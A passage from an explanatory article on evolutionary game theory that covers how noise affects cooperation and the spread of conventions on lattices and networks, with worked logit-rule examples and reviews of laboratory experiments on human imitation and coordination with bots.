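This is 0.35 for 20% initial cooperators, 0.61 for 50% and 0.85 for 80%.

Adding a small random change to every player's x prevents this collapse. In a numerical solution that started with one cooperative and one uncooperative group, the two merged into one, which then drifted towards more cooperation and kept a stable spread of values. When the benefit of cooperation was at least three times its cost, the spread centred near x = 0.8. The drift towards cooperation depended on the network's links, since the same noise led the population towards defection when all players were equally connected.

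The proof guarantees a steady spread only if the variance of the random movement, σ², is above 4 per unit of time, and a unique one only above some larger value that it does not specify. The simulations used σ² = 0.01. Noise as strong as the proof requires leaves imitation with little effect. Because the pull of imitation in the model is never stronger than 1, the most common x is then less than 1.65 times as common as the rarest, and the average probability of cooperating lies between 46% and 54%. Uniqueness remains unproved at the noise level in the simulations, so a different start could still lead to a different steady spread.

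## How does noise spread a convention?

In the prisoner's dilemma, noise affects whether cooperators survive at all. In a coordination game, it can move a population from one convention to another, and the amount of noise determines how long that takes. Players in such a game earn more by doing what their neighbours do, as when people settle on one side of the road or one file format. If everyone plays A, nobody gains by changing alone, and the same is true if everyone plays B. Without noise, a population can therefore keep either convention forever, even the worse one.

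### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Suppose two neighbours earn 1.5 each if both play A, 1 each if both play B, and nothing if they differ. All-A is payoff-dominant, meaning it is the stable outcome in which everyone earns more. A is also risk-dominant, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's term for the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. Against such a partner, A earns 0.75 on average and B earns 0.5.

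In a stag hunt, the payoff-dominant convention can differ from the risk-dominant one. Suppose two players who hunt a stag together earn 2.5 each, a player who hunts a hare earns 1.5 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts a stag alone earns nothing. All-stag is payoff-dominant. But against a partner who is equally likely to do either, hunting a stag earns 1.25 on average and hunting a hare earns 1.5, so all-hare is risk-dominant.

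In the first game, a player loses 1.5 by failing to match an A neighbour and 1 by failing to match a B neighbour. A is therefore the better choice if more than 1/(1.5 + 1), or 40%, of the player's neighbours play A. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, calls this share the cut-off. A strategy is risk-dominant when its cut-off is below one half.

The cut-off for hare is also 40%, because a player loses 1.5 by failing to match a hare hunter and 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 by failing to match a stag hunter. Players who consider only what their own choice would earn therefore treat hare in the stag hunt exactly as they treat A in the first game. Any process that spreads A among such players also spreads hare, although everyone then earns less.

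### The logit rule

Economists who study conventions usually assume that players choose a best reply instead of copying. Under the logit rule, the most common form of smoothed best response, a player picks A with probability

1 / (1 + exp((payoff of B − payoff of A) / K))

The payoffs are what A and B would each earn against the neighbours' current strategies. The curve is the same as in the Fermi rule, but a logit player compares the payoffs of its own two options instead of comparing its payoff with a neighbour's.

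With four neighbours and payoffs of 1.5 and 1, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Neighbours playing A | A would earn | B would earn | Chance of A at K = 0.25 | K = 0.5 | K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.0000001 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.998 |

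The long-run behaviour of this process follows from its potential V, which changes by the same amount as the payoff of any player who switches. V is 1.5 for each neighbouring pair that plays A, plus 1 for each pair that plays B. If a player with n A neighbours switches from B to A, n mixed pairs become A pairs and 4 − n B pairs become mixed. V therefore changes by 1.5n − (4 − n), which is also the change in the player's payoff.

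Now take two arrangements, s and s′, that differ only in one player's strategy. Under the logit rule, the chance of moving from s to s′ divided by the chance of moving back is exp((V(s′) − V(s))/K). If the probability of each arrangement is proportional to exp(V/K), the more probable one loses exactly as much probability to the other as it gains from it. The same is true of every such pair, so these probabilities never change. They are also the only ones with this property, because mistakes can turn any arrangement into any other. The probability of an arrangement in the long run is therefore

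p(s) = exp(V(s)/K) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(V/K) over all arrangements. Szabó and Hódsági (2016), in *The role of mixed strategies in spatial evolutionary games*, credit Blume with this result, which is known in physics as the Boltzmann distribution.

On a 10 by 10 grid there are 200 neighbouring pairs, so V is 300 if everyone plays A and 200 if everyone plays B. At K = 0.5, all-A is exp(200), or about 10⁸⁷, times as probable as all-B in the long run. In the stag hunt, all-hare is more probable than all-stag by the same factor.

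Miȩkisz notes in *Statistical Mechanics of Spatial Evolutionary Games* that every game with two strategies has a potential. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma, the potential has a single peak, where everyone defects, because in any other arrangement some player can raise it by defecting. In a coordination game, it has a peak at each convention and a valley between them, and noise lets the population cross the valley from one convention to the other.

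Too much noise prevents any convention from forming. If matching gives a payoff of 1 with either strategy, the grid is equivalent to the Ising model, the standard physics model of a magnet. The lecture notes *Thermodynamical behaviour in evolutionary games* give the exact noise limit for this case as K ≈ 1.13. Above this limit, both strategies remain equally common. Below it, regions of each strategy grow until one convention holds a majority, but their width increases with the square root of time, so regions ten times as wide take a hundred times as long to form.

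### A block that waits for a mistake

If players choose the best reply without error, A needs two A neighbours to be worthwhile in the example. Consider a 2 by 2 block of A among B players:

```
B  B  B  B
B  A  A  x
B  A  A  y
B  B  B  B
```

Each member of the block has two A neighbours and earns 3, more than the 2 it would earn with B. Players x and y currently play B, and each has one A neighbour. They each earn 3 and would earn only 1.5 if they switched to A. The block therefore neither shrinks nor grows.

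Suppose x plays A by mistake. Then y has two A neighbours, x and a player in the block, so A becomes its best reply. If y revises before x does, it switches to A. Both x and y then have two A neighbours, so the block is now two by three and stable again. If x revises first, it goes back to B, so about half of such mistakes succeed. Along a longer side, one successful pair is enough for the whole row to fill, because the next player in the row always has two A neighbours. The block then stays the same until another mistake occurs.

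Blume fully described the error-free version of this process. If the cut-off is between 1/4 and 1/2, every run ends in a fixed arrangement in which the risk-dominant strategy, A, occupies separate rectangles. Away from the edge of the grid, the sides of these rectangles are at least two players long. The rectangles are at least three steps apart, since a player with a rectangle on two of its sides would switch to A and join them. If the cut-off is below 1/4, a single A neighbour is enough to make a player switch. Two adjacent A players then convert the entire grid, and a lone A player converts it four times in five, failing only if it revises before any of its four neighbours.

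Mistakes can also destroy a block. If one member of a 2 by 2 block plays B by mistake, its two neighbours in the block have only one A neighbour each. If either of them revises before the first player returns to A, the block collapses. When all mistakes are equally likely, a 2 by 2 block gains a row about 60% of the time and collapses about 40%. A single mistake cannot remove a row from a block with sides of three or more, because the players next to a missing corner still have two A neighbours.

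Under the logit rule, a mistake is less likely the more payoff it loses, and changes in the potential V measure that loss. Compared with all-B, a group of A players raises V by 1 for each member and lowers it by 1.25 for each pair of neighbouring A and B players on its border. The first A player in a new row along the group's edge lowers V by 1.5, and each further one raises it by 1. Removing a row of two lowers V by 1 before it rises, while removing a row of three lowers it by 2. At low noise, a block two players wide is therefore more likely to shrink than to grow, and a block of three by three is more likely to grow.

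On the easiest route to a 3 by 3 block, V falls by 8 at the worst point, when a two by three block has one extra A player beside its long side. A given place on the grid produces such a group about once in exp(8/K) generations, which gives these rough waits on a grid of 100 by 100 players:

| K | Wait for the first growing block |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 billion generations |
| 0.4 | 50,000 generations |
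| 0.5 | 900 generations |
| 0.6 | 60 generations |

These figures are only orders of magnitude, because they ignore the number of different routes, but they show how strongly the wait depends on K. Szabó and Hódsági simulated a stag hunt in which mutual cooperation was the favoured state. At low noise, a grid of defectors with a few scattered cooperators could still last for a long time.

### Counting mistakes

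Stochastic stability is a way to predict which convention a population will have when mistakes are very rare. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the idea in 1990. An arrangement is stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays above zero as the noise goes to zero. To find which arrangements are stable, one counts the mistakes needed to reach and to leave each convention.

*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys the results. In the model that Kandori, Mailath and Rob published in 1993, everyone plays against everyone else, and each player errs with probability ε. With 101 players, if A is a best reply once 40% of a player's opponents use it, moving from all-B to all-A takes 40 mistakes and moving back takes 60. As ε shrinks, 60 mistakes become ever rarer relative to 40, so the population spends nearly all its time at A, the risk-dominant convention.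 Young's 1993 model, in which players reply to an incomplete sample of past play, also leads to the risk-dominant convention in games with two strategies.

The prediction is weak because it requires 40 of the 101 players to make mistakes in the same period. If 5% of choices are mistakes, the chance of this is about 10⁻²⁵. The wait is even longer in a larger population, so whichever convention is already in place will persist.

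Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that who interacts with whom can remove this obstacle. In his model, players on a circle each interact with the k nearest players on either side. Because A is risk-dominant, it is the best reply for anyone with half of their neighbours playing A. A run of k adjacent A players can therefore spread around the whole circle without further mistakes. When mistakes are rare, the wait for A to spread is proportional to ε to the power −k, however many players there are. If each player has two neighbours, one mistake can be enough.

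On the square lattice, A cannot spread from a small group without further mistakes, but Ellison later showed that the wait for A to take over is still short. Two mistakes at diagonally adjacent places can create a 2 by 2 block of A, because the two players next to both places then each have two A neighbours. Each further row takes only one mistake to add, and these mistakes need not coincide because the block stays in place between them. The wait is at most proportional to ε⁻², where ε is the mistake rate. At a mistake rate of 1%, a grid of 10,000 players would have about two such diagonal pairs in every generation.

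These waiting times concern the start of the spread. Blume found that local interaction is slower once enough players have adopted A. When everyone interacts with everyone and A's share is above the cut-off, every remaining player switches to A at its next revision, and the time until the last one switches grows only with the logarithm of the grid's width. With local interaction, a front has to cross the grid, which takes a time proportional to its width. However, local interaction requires A to become established in only one place. Blume calculated that a disc of 636 A players would take over a grid of any size if each player interacts with everyone within a radius of 5 and the cut-off is below 42%.

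*Coordination and local interaction*, a laboratory experiment from 1998, supports part of this account. People repeatedly played a three-player game with a payoff-dominant and a risk-dominant outcome. Fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant outcome, while people who interacted with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one.

### When the prediction depends on the kind of noise

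The counting argument assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every situation. Weidenholzer describes an objection by Bergin and Lipman. Suppose that players err with probability ε when everyone plays A, but only with probability ε² when everyone plays B, perhaps because they are more satisfied with B. The 40 mistakes needed to leave B are then as unlikely as 80 ordinary ones, while leaving A still takes 60, so B is stochastically stable. With local interaction, the conclusion that A is stochastically stable is more robust in large populations, because a small, fixed number of mistakes is enough to reach A, while leaving it takes mistakes all around the circle.

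Miȩkisz raises a different problem with population size. In one of his games with three strategies, all-B and all-C have the same potential, so each is stochastically stable with probability one half. But in a large population at a low, fixed noise level, nearly everyone plays C, because more of the possible mistakes in an all-C population carry a small loss. A player there loses 4 by switching to either of the other strategies, while a player in an all-B population loses 4 by switching to C but 8 by switching to A.

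At K = 0.5, this makes no visible difference among 100 players. With 10,000 players, the population is about 29 times as likely to be near all-C as near all-B, and with 100,000 players about 10¹⁴ times as likely. So a prediction for vanishing noise can be wrong for a large population with a little noise, although in games with two strategies the potential still favours the risk-dominant convention.

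### When the starting grid replaces mistakes

Lee and Valentinyi (2000) proved in *Noisy Contagion Without Mutation* that the risk-dominant strategy, A, can take over a two-dimensional lattice even if players never make mistakes. Each player starts with A with some positive probability and then always chooses the best reply to its nearest neighbours' strategies. If the population is large enough, everyone ends up playing A.

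This is consistent with Blume's frozen rectangles, because a rectangle freezes only if it meets no other A players outside its border. A growing block that does meet them can add rows without a mistake. On a very large grid, some block will by chance start in an area with so many A players that it becomes very wide. A wider block is more likely to meet other A players along each side, so a wide enough block almost never stops growing.

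Evilsizor and Lanchier (2013), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice: best-response dynamics*, proved the corresponding result for infinite lattices of any dimension, using the same comparison with bootstrap percolation that Lanchier and Foxall used for copying. They also ran a simulation on a 300 by 300 grid, where the risk-dominant strategy had a small initial share and only a slight advantage. The simulation froze in separate rectangles, but they call such simulations misleading because the freezing is due to the finite grid.

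A rough calculation shows how large "large enough" can be. If 10% of players start with A, there is about one diagonal pair of A players for every 50 players. Such a pair becomes a 2 by 2 block only if both players between them switch before either A player returns to B, which happens one time in six. This leaves about one lasting block per 300 players, so a block's sides must be several hundred players long before the next row can be expected to contain another one. The required size rises steeply as the initial share of A falls. In populations of ordinary size, the theorem therefore doesn't remove the need for mistakes. With a mistake rate of 1%, a side of 100 players has one mistake per generation on average, which keeps the block growing.

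### Which networks are fast

In the analysis by Montanari and Saberi (2008), *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, the wait for a convention to spread when noise is low grows exponentially with the height of the barrier the population has to cross. That height depends on how many links connect a group of A players to the rest of the network. Ellison had attributed the speed on the circle to small neighbourhoods, but Montanari and Saberi found that the number of neighbours is not what matters.

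- On networks where players have positions in space and links only to players nearby, such as lattices, the barrier has a fixed height regardless of the number of players.
- On random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, the barrier grows in proportion to the number of players, unless A's advantage is very large.
- On lattices with additional long-distance links, the result depends on how quickly such links become rarer with distance. If they are rare enough, A spreads until small, tightly connected regions hold it up. If they are common, the barrier again grows with the population.

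In the example with payoffs of 1.5 and 1, each player has four neighbours on both the lattice and the random network. On the lattice, only the first player in each new row has to adopt A by mistake, and V never falls by more than 8. The random network has hardly any short loops, so a player next to a group of A players usually has just one A neighbour. Every new member then has to join by mistake, which lowers V by another 1.5 each time, and V has fallen by 152.5 by the time the group has 100 members. If A's payoff were more than three times B's, one A neighbour would be enough to make a player switch, and the barrier would disappear.

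Long-distance links speed up an epidemic because one contact can transmit a disease. But they slow the spread of a convention that people adopt only if several neighbours have it, because scattered contacts give an adopter no support.

*Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2014) gives a bound, valid for every network, on how long an innovation takes to spread when noise is well above zero. If players follow the logit rule, the error rate is at least 5% and the innovation pays at least 150% more than the existing convention, the innovation spreads widely in fewer than 80 revisions per player on average. The error rate is the chance that a player adopts the innovation when none of its neighbours has it, and payoffs are averages over neighbours.

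A large, well-mixed population shows how a threshold can arise. The table gives the chance that a revising player chooses A at an error rate of 5%, for an innovation that pays 50% more than B and one that pays 150% more:

| Share already playing A | Chance of choosing A, 50% gain | Chance of choosing A, 150% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 12.9% |
| 15% | 13.7% | 19.8% |
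| 20% | 18.7% | 29.3% |
| 30% | 32.4% | 53.7% |

With a gain of 150%, the chance of choosing A is higher than A's current share until A has a large majority, so the share keeps rising and passes one half after six or seven revisions per player. With a gain of 50%, the share stalls just below 10%, where the chance of choosing A equals A's share. An error rate of 6% would be just enough to prevent this stall.

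The network matters most where the gain and the noise are too small for adoption to rise everywhere. On the four-neighbour lattice, an error rate of 5% corresponds to K = 1.36. At this noise level, the barrier of 8 is low enough for growing blocks of adopters to form almost at once, even though a well-mixed population with the same 50% gain would stay stuck.

### When players copy instead

Copying and best reply can lead to different results in the same game. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 2.5 and 1.5, a hare hunter always earns 6 from its four neighbours. A stag hunter on a straight front has three stag-hunting neighbours and earns 7.5, so a hare hunter opposite who compares payoffs will copy it. Under best reply, the same hare hunter would keep hunting hare, because it has only one stag-hunting neighbour and would earn 2.5 by switching.

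At a corner, however, a stag hunter has two stag-hunting neighbours and earns 5, less than the hare hunters beside it. A group of stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters therefore shrinks from its corners. A group of hare hunters surrounded by stag hunters cannot expand past its straight sides, and its members sometimes copy neighbouring stag hunters who earn more. Whichever strategy surrounds the other has the advantage, so the outcome can depend on the starting arrangement.

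In simulations from the lecture notes *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation*, the Fermi rule at low noise can lead to either all cooperators or all defectors in part of the stag hunt region, depending on the starting state and chance. In a related game at K = 0.3, horizontal and diagonal fronts moved in opposite directions. Islands of either strategy then shrank, and the strategy that formed a connected area across the grid early on won.

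Noise selects between conventions less reliably under copying than under the logit rule, because a logit player can always reintroduce a lost strategy and a copying player cannot. Even at very high noise, where the logit rule leaves both strategies equally common, the Fermi copying rule becomes the voter model, and the outcome still depends on the starting state.

But copying can favour the better convention. Szabó and Hódsági found that, on the square lattice, copying at K = 0.3 let cooperators win some stag hunts that defectors win under the logit rule. Weidenholzer reports similar results from economics. Robson and Vega-Redondo found that imitation with randomly matched partners leads to the payoff-dominant convention, and other models show that imitation can do so among neighbours too. Weidenholzer's explanation is that imitators look at who has done well and do not weigh the risk of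 failing to match.

Players who can move may also reach the better convention, even if they choose best replies. In a model by Ely that Weidenholzer describes, players choose one of two locations as well as a strategy. If everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy in one location, a single player who moves to the empty one by mistake and plays the payoff-dominant strategy there attracts all the others. The change then takes only one mistake instead of many, whatever the size of the population. If space in each location is limited, as in a model by Anwar, both conventions can persist side by side.

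## Do people copy with noise, and does it help groups?

People who play lattice games in a laboratory change strategy far more erratically than simulated players usually do, and fixed neighbours have seldom made them more cooperative. Traulsen and colleagues measured this switching in an experiment in which 400 students played the prisoner's dilemma for money. Each group of 16 filled a 4 by 4 grid with joined edges and played 25 rounds. Students saw what each of their four neighbours had chosen and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 the computer moved everyone to a new place after each round. Cooperation began at about 70% in both kinds of group and then declined, with no significant difference between them.

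Some of the switching cannot have been copying, because it happened when all four neighbours were playing the student's current strategy. Cooperators with four cooperating neighbours defected in the next round 28% of the time (only 45 decisions), and defectors with four defecting neighbours cooperated 25% of the time (1,400 decisions).

At the start, 38% of all choices also broke the imitate-the-best rule. This share shrank by about 4% per round, to roughly 15% by the end. Since a random choice agrees with the rule half the time, these figures would mean that students chose at random about 76% of the time at first and 30% at the end. Traulsen and colleagues simulated players with these rates of random choice. Cooperation in the simulation matched the students' level, and fixing the neighbours made little difference.

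### Larger lattices

A 4 by 4 grid leaves little room for clusters of cooperators, so *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) placed 169 students on a 13 by 13 grid with eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid each player 7 cents, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and everything else paid nothing. These payoffs match the simplified game with b = 1.43. The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 rounds with neighbours who changed every round, and another 58 with fixed neighbours.

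Cooperation started above 50% in the first stage and fell for about 25 rounds before levelling off. In the second stage it stayed around 20%. When neighbours became fixed again, it rose to 32% and then fell back to a similar level. Grujić and colleagues also simulated the imitate-the-best rule on a grid of this size with the same payoffs. The simulated grid ended with either no cooperators or almost all cooperators, never the low, lasting level seen in the students.

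Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same payoffs with 1,229 high-school students. They placed 625 of them on a 25 by 25 lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Over 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, cooperation followed nearly the same curve in both groups, dropping quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30%.

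Both experiments found a pattern that Grujić and colleagues call moody conditional cooperation. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the third stage of the 169-player experiment, they cooperated again more than half the time when at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected seldom cooperated next, and did so slightly less often when more neighbours had cooperated. In the stage with changing neighbours, students who had just cooperated no longer responded to how many neighbours had cooperated, which suggests that they had been rewarding and punishing particular people. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated a mixture of moody conditional cooperators, steady cooperators and steady defectors, and found that the shape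 of the network did not affect cooperation.

This complicates the idea of an error rate. In a copying model, a player who defects among four cooperators has switched at random, but a student who does the same may be exploiting generous neighbours on purpose. Grujić and colleagues think at least part of the apparent randomness is deliberate.

### Do payoffs influence people at all?

It is hard to tell from choices alone whether people imitate high earners, because the highest earner on these grids is nearly always a defector, so anyone who defects seems to be imitating. In the 169-player experiment, more than 70% of choices matched the highest-earning neighbour's, but the match was about as good when Grujić and colleagues shuffled the students' positions in the data a thousand times, keeping each student's sequence of choices. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the largest payoff gap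 a student could see did not predict the student's next choice.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, ran a similar test on the data from the 400 students. The students' choices matched their best neighbour's about 75% of the time, slightly but significantly more often than after shuffling. Students also changed strategy in the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or not.

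In the cleanest test, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play 50 rounds on 4 by 4 lattices. Players saw their neighbours' choices and earnings in five sessions, and only the choices in the other four. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within ten rounds in both versions, but players who could see earnings responded more strongly to them.

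According to their fitted equation, players changed strategy about 29% of the time when payoffs were equal. When a neighbour was 12 points ahead, in a game where mutual cooperation earned 5 points per neighbour, they changed about 47% of the time if they could see the earnings and 36% if they could not. So payoffs influence people weakly, and mostly when the gap is large. Grujić and Lenaerts note that a player may also react emotionally to being outearned, which would look the same in the data as imitation.

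### Is the noise in the useful range?

To compare people with the lattice models, we need an estimate of K. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi curve to their students' choices, using the earnings gap to the best-earning neighbour with the other strategy, and found β = 1.20 ± 0.25. They do not state the unit of payoff. If it is the euro, K is 0.83 euros, or about 2.8 in the simplified game's units, where mutual cooperation pays 1. If it is ten cents, the unit shown on the students' displays, K is about 0.28 in the simplified game's units, close to the best level for the square lattice.

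The number of switches suggests that the unit is euros. If it were ten cents, a cooperator would copy a defector who was 0.40 euros ahead 99% of the time, and a defector would almost never copy a cooperator who was that far behind. Over 25 rounds, switches to defection would outnumber switches to cooperation by several hundred. But this difference cannot exceed the number of cooperators at the start, which was 168 in the 15 groups with fixed neighbours.

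The equation from Grujić and Lenaerts gives a similar result. Its slope for players who could see earnings corresponds to a K of about 15.5 points, or 3.1 when payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation pays 1. That is 0.31 euros, much less than the 0.83 in the earlier experiment, where the stakes were three times as high. Noise may grow with the stakes, in which case paying people more would not make them more precise. But two experiments with different fitting methods are weak evidence for this.

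Both estimates of K are more than twice the highest value at which cooperators survive on the square lattice at b = 1.03. People also switch strategies without anyone to copy, at rates several times the 5% that nearly wipes out cooperation in Nowak and May's model at high temptation. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* notes that much of the theory has focused on populations where such switches are rare.

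Still, these experiments did not test whether moderate noise helps. A defector earned between 20% and 43% more from a cooperator than another cooperator did. Under the Fermi rule on the square lattice, cooperators survive only when this advantage is no more than about 8%, so at the temptations in these experiments they would die out at every K. A test would need a much smaller temptation and some way to vary how precisely people compare payoffs.

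### When fixed neighbours did help

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued that earlier experiments had used the wrong payoffs. Their argument relied on a theoretical result that, when players copy neighbours in proportion to payoff, cooperation succeeds if its benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours. To test this, they placed people on a ring with 2, 4 or 6 neighbours each. Cooperating cost 10 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 units.

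In the laboratory, 109 students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high when positions on the ring were fixed and declined when the computer reshuffled them. Rand and colleagues then recruited 1,163 people online to play 15 rounds in groups of about 24, testing every combination of ratio and number of neighbours. Cooperation levelled off in the second half when the ratio was greater than the number of neighbours, and otherwise kept falling. In the networks where it levelled off, cooperators formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

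For other prisoner's dilemmas, the corresponding ratio is (R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S). Applied to the main experiments, it gives:

| Fixed network | Neighbours | Ratio | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 lattice, 25 rounds | 4 | 3 | declined, as with changing neighbours |
| 13 by 13 lattice | 8 | 5.67 | about 20% |
| 25 by 25 lattice | 4 | 5.67 | about 30% |
| ring, 50 rounds | 2 | 6 | high and stable |
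| 4 by 4 lattice, 50 rounds | 4 | 5 | about 30% |

The condition explains the first two failures. It also explains the result of *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), which found no significant difference in contributions between five kinds of network with 24 players each. Rand and colleagues calculate a ratio of 2.67 for that experiment, in which each player had five neighbours. But two lattices in the table meet the condition, and cooperation failed on both.

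Errors may account for some of the difference. In the successful networks, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1% of the time, against 14.1% in the others. Random switching breaks up clusters, so the ratio has to be higher. Rand and colleagues calculated that with an error rate of 5.1%, it must be above 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. The 2020 experiment had a ratio of 5, so slightly more frequent errors would have raised the threshold above it. Grujić and Lenaerts themselves suggest that the margin may need to be larger.

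Rand and colleagues offer two other reasons for the result on the 25 by 25 lattice, which had a ratio of 5.67. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and high-school students may experiment more than older players. There is little evidence for either reason.

The error rate may also depend on the game. Rand and colleagues suspect that the 400 students switched so often because they correctly judged that cooperation had poor prospects. Most models, by contrast, keep the noise constant.

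Stable cooperation on the ring does not show that people were copying successful neighbours. When the benefit-to-cost ratio is greater than the number of neighbours, one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating, so people who cooperate as long as they do not lose by it would also keep cooperating. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulated players who learn from the results of their own choices. As in the experiments, when each player had two neighbours, they cooperated more on a fixed network than on a reshuffled one at a ratio of 6, but not at a ratio of 2.

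Another explanation is direct reciprocity, in which people return what a particular neighbour did to them. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) argues for this and notes that cooperation on fixed networks rises when players can choose separately for each neighbour. In most lattice games, a player can punish one defector only by defecting against every neighbour, which harms one other player if there are two neighbours and seven if there are eight. Rand and colleagues object that earlier experiments also kept neighbours fixed, which made reciprocity possible, and cooperation declined anyway. However, reciprocity is also more rewarding when the benefit is large, so their objection does not rule out this explanation.

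The condition also applies to a different kind of copying from the Fermi rule. In the simplified game with four neighbours, this kind of copying allows cooperation up to b = 5/3, far above the limit under the Fermi rule. The ring experiments therefore support the idea that fixed neighbours can help cooperation, but provide little evidence about whether noise in comparing payoffs does.

### Programmed players that move at random

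Noise has helped human groups finish a different kind of task faster. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people online for a colouring problem on 230 networks of 20 players. Each player chose orange, green or purple and saw only their neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to reach a colouring in which no two neighbours matched. Everyone earned a bonus if the group succeeded, and the bonus shrank with the time taken.

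Thirty groups consisted only of people. Each of ten other set-ups had 20 groups, with bots (programmed players) in three of the twenty places. The bots differed in how often they moved at random and where they sat in the network. Bots that occasionally moved at random and sat in central places shortened the median solution time by 55.6%. The gain was largest on hard problems. People also changed how they played with each other, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' own neighbours.

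A wrong move can help solve the problem. Suppose two neighbours, X and Y, are both orange, and each also has a green neighbour and a purple one. Any colour X or Y picks will clash with a neighbour, so a player who switches only to reduce its own clashes keeps its colour. If Y turns green by chance, it stops clashing with X but clashes with its green neighbour. That neighbour may be free to turn purple or orange, which would remove the clash. Without random moves the clash can persist, but very frequent random moves would create new clashes as fast as players removed old ones. A central bot has short paths to most of the network, so the effects of its moves have less far to travel.

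In this task, either the whole group earns the bonus or nobody does, so nobody gains by exploiting anyone else. The task is hard because each player sees only part of the network. In a prisoner's dilemma, a random switch to defection inside a cluster of cooperators raises the defector's payoff, and others may copy it. The colouring problem is closer to the spread of a convention, where mistakes let a population leave a state that nobody can improve alone, although here neighbours need different colours instead of matching ones. Gächter, an economist who commented on the study, compared the task to a stag hunt.

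When people played a stag hunt, the shape of the network mattered less than simulations had predicted. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) compared a network full of tightly linked groups with a random one. Players reached the better outcome no more often on the grouped network, and they did not consistently choose the best reply to their neighbours' last moves. Simulations matched the results once they used the rule people had followed.

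Bots have also raised cooperation in a social dilemma in a different way, by changing who was linked to whom. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, had 1,024 people play a public goods game in 64 networks where players could change partners. Bots that intervened in these choices, using only local information, raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4% by the end of the game.
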